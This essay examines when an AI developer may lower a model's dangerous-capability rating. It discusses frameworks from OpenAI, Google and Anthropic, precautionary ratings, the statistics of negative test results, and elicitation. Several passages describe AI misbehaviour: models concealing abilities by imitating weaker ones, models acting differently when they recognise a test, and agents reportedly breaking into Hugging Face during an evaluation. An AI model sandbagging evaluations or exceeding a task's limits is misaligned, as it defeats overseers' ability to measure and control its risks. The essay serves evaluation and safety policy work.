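# When evidence justifies lowering an AI model's dangerous capability classification

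## How a model receives a dangerous capability classification, and what lowering it means

A dangerous capability classification is a developer's formal finding that an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, or its decision to treat the model as if it can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Abilities that could lead to such harm include helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems.

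A model in a higher class needs stronger safeguards, which limit harm without removing the dangerous capability itself: training the model to refuse, filtering and monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and protecting its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Safeguards cost money and can disrupt users' work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the new checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. An overly high classification therefore imposes ongoing expense and disruption, but setting it too low leaves a dangerous model underprotected.

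Developers mostly classify their own models, under policies they wrote themselves. Law has begun to apply to these policies, and OpenAI (2026) has explained how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI issued the first version of its framework in December 2023, when no model was near the dangerous levels, and it focused then on noticing when models approached them. Several models have since received higher classifications. The policies barely address what would justify a downgrade, a move from a higher classification to a lower one.

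### Three company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three areas and sets two levels in each. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Each level has a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do to be classified at that level.

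| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
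| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The rating process begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a given capability level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group may weigh everything it knows, including how far it trusts the tests, and may ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies before it decides. It then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model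 rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies models using Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, which have a lower threshold and cover significant but lesser risks. To decide whether a model has reached a level, Google assesses its inherent risk, which is the risk it would pose with no mitigations. Google then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards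 are in place.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, applies its familiar labels, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced them in 2023. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, a model that reached certain thresholds had to have the ASL-3 standard of security, deployment safeguards, or both. "Lowering a model from ASL-3" could therefore mean a new finding about the model or only lighter protections. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's revisions. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research concerns AI that doubles the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the 2018–2024 rate. Doubling researchers' productivity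 alone does not meet this threshold. Version 3.3, in effect from 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's framework is due to change as well. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the document to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was already in progress. No new version seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so the thresholds in the table still apply.

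### Why testers speak of a lower bound

Nobody can determine a model's abilities just by inspecting its weights, so testers have to draw them out. This work, called elicitation, involves finding prompts that bring out the model's best performance, giving it tools and added software, allowing it more computing time per answer, or training it further. Someone with more patience, better tools or a newer technique may get more out of the same model than the testers did. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what someone could draw out, now or later.

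To avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests at the highest settings it offers, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further, since outsiders could do the same. Even so, it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In its review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

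One test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much refusals can lower a capability score. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten, hands-on knowledge that a biological attack would require, and its indicative threshold is 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a raw score of 63%, but Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures. A reader who saw only the raw score might take it as grounds for a lower classification, even though much of the shortfall came from safety training.

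### Ratings given as a precaution

Because of this uncertainty, many of the high ratings are precautionary. A developer that can't rule a capability out puts the model in the higher class without having found that the capability is there. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model had passed the threshold that requires them. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that could browse the web and run code. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry while stating in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

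The evidence behind that decision was mixed. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, every model OpenAI tested, including ChatGPT agent, scored below the median expert. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten questions chosen because they depend on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They judged that it gave substantial help to graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience, but they also saw errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They thought a beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, but they worried about beginners who were resourceful and persistent.

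OpenAI's deciding argument was that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and a series of small improvements could carry a model across it without any single test showing the change. This argument is sensible, but it also makes the rating hard to lower later, because a slightly worse score on one test is weak evidence that a model has fallen back below the threshold. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, the same precautionary rating in almost the same words.

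More than a year later, the biological rating of OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, was still precautionary. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level. It scored 56% on a set of virology problems, where the threshold was 31%, a score that about four in five experts would not reach. It fell short only on repairing published protocols, scoring 45% against a threshold of 54% even after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High, but added that further laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". It is unusual for a developer to name in advance a kind of evidence that could lower a rating.

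In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold as then written. But it conceded that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. A company that wanted to lower the classification of a similarly capable model would have to make the same kind of subjective judgement.

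### Astra in cybersecurity: from suspicion to finding

Like the biological ratings, Astra's cybersecurity rating began as a precaution, but OpenAI later confirmed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for confirmation, it tightened security, extended its monitoring of the model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

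Working exploits were the deciding evidence for Astra's classification. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core of the system, and supervised it without offering knowledge or ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and after 29 hours had chained them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also built a working exploit for the kernel within 12 hours.

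OpenAI relied less on standard test scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

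Some of the evidence is inconclusive. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led trials covered a browser and a kernel. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, but OpenAI also reports that the firm observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A critic could argue that it is generous to count these results as "many" systems. Still, the evidence is much stronger than in the biological case, because a working exploit proves that the model can produce it, even if Astra fails later tests.

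The same model has three ratings, each for a different reason. It is rated Critical in cybersecurity because it demonstrated that level of capability, High in biology as a precaution, and below High in AI self-improvement because it stayed under the thresholds. A case for lowering one rating would not apply to the others.

### The way up and the way down

The frameworks give detailed procedures for raising a classification. OpenAI requires an assessment of each new frontier model it plans to release, and another if it changes how an existing model is available, for example by letting customers train it further or by publishing its weights. It starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it has warning before a model reaches them. It also reassesses later versions of a model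 if their abilities have materially grown.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide very little guidance on lowering a classification. After reading a report on a new model, OpenAI's advisory group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI does not list withdrawing an earlier finding among these options, and it sets no standard of evidence for doing so. A smaller or modified model derived from one that did not reach High ordinarily needs no extra measures, but OpenAI has no matching rule for when a model derived from a High one may drop the rating. Google comes closest to a downward step. When a model trips an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold to restore a sensible margin. This does not settle what would happen to a model already found to have reached the critical level. Anthropic's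 log has many revisions to its thresholds, but no entry describes moving a model to a lower class.

Part of the explanation is probably practical, since companies replace their models every few months and it is easier to let an old rating lapse with its model than to argue about it. A needless downgrade is also a more serious mistake than a needless High rating, because it could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas the High rating causes friction and expense. But a precautionary rating passes easily from one model to its successor, as the biological one did from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5. If nobody says what would end it, a measure meant for a period of doubt becomes permanent by default.

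### Five grounds for a lower rating

An argument for lowering a model's classification may concern the model, the world around it, or only the classification rules. Each kind of argument needs different evidence.

One ground for lowering a classification is better evidence about an unchanged model. This ground best suits precautionary ratings, because they rest on doubt that evidence could in principle resolve. The laboratory studies that OpenAI mentions for Astra would provide this kind of evidence. They are uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, and they could confirm the High rating as easily as remove it. Astra's cybersecurity rating seems very unlikely to be lowered on this ground, because new evidence would have to show why exploits that worked don't justify the rating.

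A developer may also change the model, by training it without certain material or by trying to remove what it has learned. The change has to reduce the capability itself, so teaching the model to refuse doesn't count. This is why OpenAI tests versions that seldom refuse or adjusts the scores for refusals. The new version also has to stay incapable even if someone determined tries to restore the capability.

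Whether changes in the world can lower an unchanged model's rating depends on how the developer worded the threshold. OpenAI measures the biological help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable AI since then does not reduce the measured help. Its cybersecurity thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, and how hard those targets are to attack can change. If defenders repaired their systems thoroughly enough, a model that met the Critical description in 2026 might no longer meet it some years later, even with the same weights. OpenAI treats the availability of similar models elsewhere as a possible reason to adjust the safeguards it requires, not as a reason to reclassify a model.

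A developer can also change the threshold itself. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. The revision did not make any model less persuasive. A revision may well be justified if the old wording tracked the danger poorly, which is the reason Anthropic gave for changing its weapons threshold in May 2026. It still deserves suspicion when a model is about to cross the threshold. Changing the tests can have a similar effect while attracting less attention. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three biological tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold because they may be saturated, meaning that strong models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. Astra would then exceed the threshold on one of two tests instead of three of four, with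 no change in its capabilities.

Stronger safeguards, the remaining ground, are the easiest to confuse with a downgrade. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose to 91.5%, from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole reduced the risk enough for release, but it left the rating at Critical. Safeguards lower the residual risk without removing the capability, which is still available to anyone who steals the weights or finds a way past the refusals. Lowering the classification because of the safeguards would also remove the company's obligation to keep them, since that obligation comes from the high classification.

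## What a negative test result can and cannot show

A developer that wants to lower a precautionary rating without changing the model usually has to argue that testers looked for the capability and did not find it. The strength of that argument depends on how likely they were to find the capability if it was there. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives a medical example. A trial comparing two treatments for variceal bleeding, which is bleeding from swollen veins, enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation called for 1,800. With 100 patients, it had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference if one existed. The trial detected no difference, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

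A negative result on a capability test is uninformative if the testers left out a tool that the task requires, because the model would have failed whether or not it had the capability.

### How far one negative should lower the estimate

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on what a negative result is worth. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability before the test that the model is capable. "Capable" here means that someone using the best methods available at the time could get the model to meet the capability threshold. The test's sensitivity is the share of capable models it catches, and its specificity is the share of incapable models it correctly passes. After a negative result, the probability that the model is capable anyway is:

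prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

Suppose that experts put the prior probability that a model is capable at 30%, and that the test detects 80% of capable models and passes 95% of incapable ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be capable, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would also pass 665 of the 700 incapable models, so about 8% of the 725 models that passed would be capable. If the test detected only half of the capable models, it would miss 150 of them, or about 18% of 815 passes. With a sensitivity of 5%, like that of the bleeding trial, the share would be exactly 30%, the same as the prior.

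The probability that a model has a dangerous capability after a negative result depends as much on the prior as on the test. With a prior of 5%, a negative from the better test lowers the probability to about 1%, but with a prior of 60% it lowers it only to 24%. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology mainly because earlier models had already come close to the threshold, which was in effect an argument for a high prior. A negative result that would settle the question for a small, old model may therefore leave it largely open for a new flagship.

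The strength of a negative result also depends on how often the test raises false alarms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) imagines a red-teaming campaign, in which experts attack a model to provoke harmful output. The campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, so its failure is weak evidence of safety. In the worked example, such a failure would leave a 22% probability that the model is dangerous, far more than after a negative result from the test that catches only 80% of dangerous models. Readers therefore need to know how often a developer's attacks succeed against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

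### What a run of failed attempts rules out

Testers often give a model the same kind of task many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n failures and no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through a major vascular injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

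By the same rule, 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of 1%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). How much this matters depends on how long it takes to detect a failed attempt. An attacker can quickly test whether an exploit runs, discard 99 failures and keep the one that works. Someone following faulty laboratory instructions might lose months before discovering the fault. A low success rate is therefore probably much better protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

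Widely used models also get far more attempts than any test can include. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. The experiment measured failures to refuse, not capability, but the same arithmetic applies to any output a model produces rarely.

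Researchers can estimate some of these rates without waiting for the rare event. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaved more often, then reweighted the results to fit the original, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test query was to draw out a behaviour and extrapolated from the most successful queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But these forecasts assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. Neither method can account for an attacker who uses a different kind of tool.

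The rule of three also leaves out everything known before the test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When they included that experience in the prior, the upper limit fell to 0.11%. For an AI model, earlier experience may raise or lower the estimate. If closely related models do well on similar tasks, a short run of failures is a poor reason to assume that the model can't do the tested task.

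### Why repeating the same test adds little

These calculations assume that each negative result provides new evidence. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, two negatives would lower the 8% in the worked example to 2%, and a third would lower it to 0.4%. Repeating the first test does not achieve this, because whatever caused a miss is often still there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system was released, and more tests in plain English would not have exposed it.

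Suppose that three-quarters of the misses in the example have a fixed cause of this kind and the rest are bad luck. Repeating the test removes only the misses due to bad luck. If false alarms also recur on the same models, the probability that the model is capable levels off at about 6% however many times the testers repeat the work, and most of the doubt left after the first run remains.

The same problem weakens the rule of three. Testers usually write prompts in families, each based on one template, and prompts in the same family tend to fail together. Kaur uses a standard survey correction, which divides the nominal count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how alike its members' results are. If 300 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest ρ of 0.1, they count as about 88 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The new figure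 is approximate, but the limit certainly rises. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the model's last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Nigeria nearly declared itself free of wild polio on the basis of surveillance that was much weaker in some districts than in others. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an earlier study, using data up to March 2015, put the probability of elimination at 84%. The earlier study also estimated that, if the virus had survived, surveillance would almost certainly find a case by the end of 2015. It found none by then, but the virus reappeared in the northeastern state of Borno in July 2016. Because surveillance was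 so uneven, another month without a detected case nationwide was poor evidence about the districts with the worst coverage.

### The period a rating has to cover

A model that really was below the threshold when tested may cross it later, with the same weights, because someone has found a better way to use it. A negative result can therefore become outdated while the rating based on it still applies. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among leading AI developers, warns that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a release. It suggests leaving a buffer for such improvements or giving the results a limited period of validity.

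A country free of a disease this year may import it next year, so animal-health researchers account for that risk when they rely on past negative surveys. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a parasitic tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, updates the probability of infection after each year's negative surveys, then accounts for the chance that the parasite arrives during the following year. If P is the probability after the surveys and q is the chance of introduction, the new probability is P + q − Pq. Subtracting Pq avoids double-counting the case in which the parasite was already present and is introduced again.

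For an AI model, q is the chance that a new method lifts it over the threshold during the period. Nobody knows this figure, but suppose it is 10% a year. The 8% in the worked example then becomes 17% for a rating that lasts a year. The table shows the results for other tests and periods, with the prior still at 30%.

| Test sensitivity | Day of the test | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
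| 50% | 18% | 21% | 27% | 41% |
| 80% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 95% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 29% |

On the day of testing, the best test leaves a quarter as much doubt as the middle one. After three years, the two leave nearly the same doubt, because most of the risk by then comes from methods developed after the test. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by shortening the period a result covers than by improving the test.

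The result depends heavily on the guess for q. A yearly chance of 5% would give 13% after one year, and 20% would give 27%. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a livestock disease in Georgia and Armenia, lacked a full risk assessment and used both 1% and 5% in its calculation. A developer could likewise publish a range. But if the Forum is right that methods improve fastest soon after a release, the developer should probably not spread the risk evenly over time.

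Retesting shortens the period that each result has to cover. After three months, the probability in the middle row has risen to 11%. A negative retest using the latest methods would lower it to about 2% if the retest's errors were independent of the first test's. If the retest had the same weaknesses as the first test, it would catch most newly acquired capability but nothing the first test missed, and the probability would fall only to 9%. Either way, the developer has to be able to restore the higher rating and its safeguards if a retest is positive. It can't do that for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The original result then has to cover an indefinite period, and at 10% a year the probability reaches 68% after ten years.

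### Whether any model could ever be cleared

One could object that this reasoning would never allow a model's rating to be lowered, because testers may always have missed something and next year's methods are unknown. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioural tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, unless the model cooperates. If a model draws finer distinctions between inputs than its evaluator does, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as a weaker model would. A model that draws coarser distinctions cannot fake the ones it lacks, so thorough testing exposes it. Pressing the model harder does not remove this limit. A more discerning evaluator can help against imperfect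 concealment, but no evaluator that sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

A decision to lower a rating doesn't require the certainty that the proof rules out. The calculation can include possible concealment like any other cause of a missed capability. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability perfectly, the test's sensitivity can't exceed 90%, and the probability in the worked example can't fall below about 4%. That minimum rises with the chance of concealment. Mahran also leaves open whether a given model could work out the answers needed for a successful imitation, which seems less likely for a weak model than for a strong one.

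Developers already accept negative evidence when they first classify a model. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement without proving that no method could take it over the threshold. Similarly, *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* explains that it is impossible to prove absolutely that scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, is absent. The European Union therefore replaced the status of "scrapie-free" with "negligible risk". How small a risk counts as negligible for an AI model depends on how the harm from a mistaken downgrade compares with the burden of keeping the safeguards.

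A large margin below the threshold makes the remaining risk easier to accept. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that if a model is far below a threshold, even a significant measurement error would not put it close. The margin also protects against future methods that raise every model's score a little, since the increase would not be enough to reach the threshold. Trials with people can use a related approach, equivalence testing, to check whether any benefit from the model is smaller than a set margin. But margins are least helpful for models near a threshold, which are the ones developers most need to classify. Astra's biological scores, for instance, are too high to support an argument that it is far below the High level.

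Developers can also limit the claim to particular attackers. Kaur finds that a negative result is almost worthless as evidence that no procedure could produce a rare output. A claim about people with basic training, modest budgets and public tools is much easier to test. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is already limited in this way, and the Forum recommends matching the testing effort to what realistic adversaries could do. The narrower claim also holds only for a limited time, because a technique that needs a specialist team today may be free to download next year.

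I think the most useful reply to a sceptic of negative results comes from polio surveillance, where officials check that the system can detect something.

A child can suddenly lose the use of a limb for many reasons other than polio. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) explains that the World Health Organization expects countries to find at least one such non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If doctors report fewer, the absence of polio reports is weak evidence that polio is absent.

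Repeated negative results from a weak test can be strong evidence that something is absent, but only if it would be common enough for the test to find. Watkins and colleagues estimated that Australia's polio surveillance system had only an 8.2% chance per month of detecting an infection present in 1 person per 100,000. Five years of negative results still raised the probability that the country was free of polio from 50% to 96.9%, even allowing for new importations. For an infection present in 1 person per million, the same results raised it only to 56.5%.

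Nightingale and colleagues estimated each step between an infection and a laboratory result for each district in Nigeria. Their model gives an 85% probability that the country was free of wild poliovirus in mid-2016, when the virus was still present, and 98% by August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped. The 15% chance that the virus remained in 2016 would have been a reason not to declare it gone at that point.

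The equivalent for AI is a positive control, a model known to have the capability, which shows whether the test can detect it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. A few successes would not be enough, because a test that detects ten capable models out of ten could still have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. To support the 80% sensitivity in the worked example with 95% confidence, the test would have to detect 14 out of 14. The control models would also need to resemble the model under review, including in any tendency to behave differently when they recognise a test.

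## Tests of the model under strong elicitation

Whether a test detects a model's capability depends heavily on how hard the testers try to elicit it. Even a thorough attempt gives only what OpenAI calls a lower bound, so a developer that cites a low score to justify a downgrade has to show what the testers tried and how much higher the score might go.

### What a serious attempt involves

Testers first decide whose efforts to imitate. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but not build a model of its quality from scratch. Testing a claim about amateurs with public tools would take less work.

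The testers then need a version of the model that does not refuse. SecureBio calls such a version "railfree", meaning that the developer has switched off the filters around the model and the model has no trained tendency to refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version of an OpenAI model set a record on a task that tests getting past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, although SecureBio judged its approach inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task outright, so testing only that version would have left the capability unmeasured. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

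The model also needs the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line, and software, called a harness or scaffold, that feeds it results, stores its notes and keeps it working on a long task. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a test without tools cannot show that a model is below that threshold.

Long runs and repeated attempts cost money, but testers who skimp on them may miss a capability. Many current models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before acting, and testers should use the highest. They can also put the same question to several copies of the model and take the most common answer, or let it try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into prepared systems. Someone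 searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

Testers should train the model further if an attacker could. This clearly applies to open-weight models, and also to a closed model if its developer lets customers fine-tune it or someone could plausibly steal its weights.

Someone also has to read the failed runs, because a table of scores doesn't show why the model failed. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool, from real limits of the model. Between these are obstacles that some attackers could overcome in some settings. Readers need to know what caused the failures to judge whether next year's methods could overcome them.

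### How far an unchanged model's score can move

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and reaching that score without it would take compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

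Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, illustrates the calculation. After learning to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, it beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains above 5 for most of the techniques they reviewed, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the main training. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any individual estimate. Many of the gains were confined to one kind of task.

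The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers can't expect to gain as much by adding them. But newer measurements show that changes to a model's setup that take few resources can still raise its score greatly.

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. It does not test dangerous capabilities, but testers have run the same models on it under two setups. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

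The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested without these features. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed a certain length. Turning on the two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The original score was low because the test left out settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

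The table compares four models under both setups. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
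| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Suppose a score of 90% on this test marked a model as dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra would score almost 20 points below that threshold on the standard setup and well above it on the adapted one. To guard against such surprises, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level believed to be dangerous. A buffer of 25 points, the amount GPT-5.6 Sol gained, would lower the threshold to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score would exceed it, but those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would not, even though both models scored above 97% on the adapted setup. A buffer based on one model's past gains may therefore be far too small for the next model.

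Spending more on the standard setup did not close the gap with the adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, and the maximum-effort run cost $26,100. On the adapted setup, ARC Prize recorded 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none", in a run that cost about $23,500. A large testing budget is therefore poor evidence of strong elicitation unless the testers also chose suitable software.

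ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it wants to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, with each model keeping its own notes. That is a reasonable aim for a ranking. But a dangerous capability classification has to reflect what an attacker could do with the model and any software available, so the adapted figure is the relevant one.

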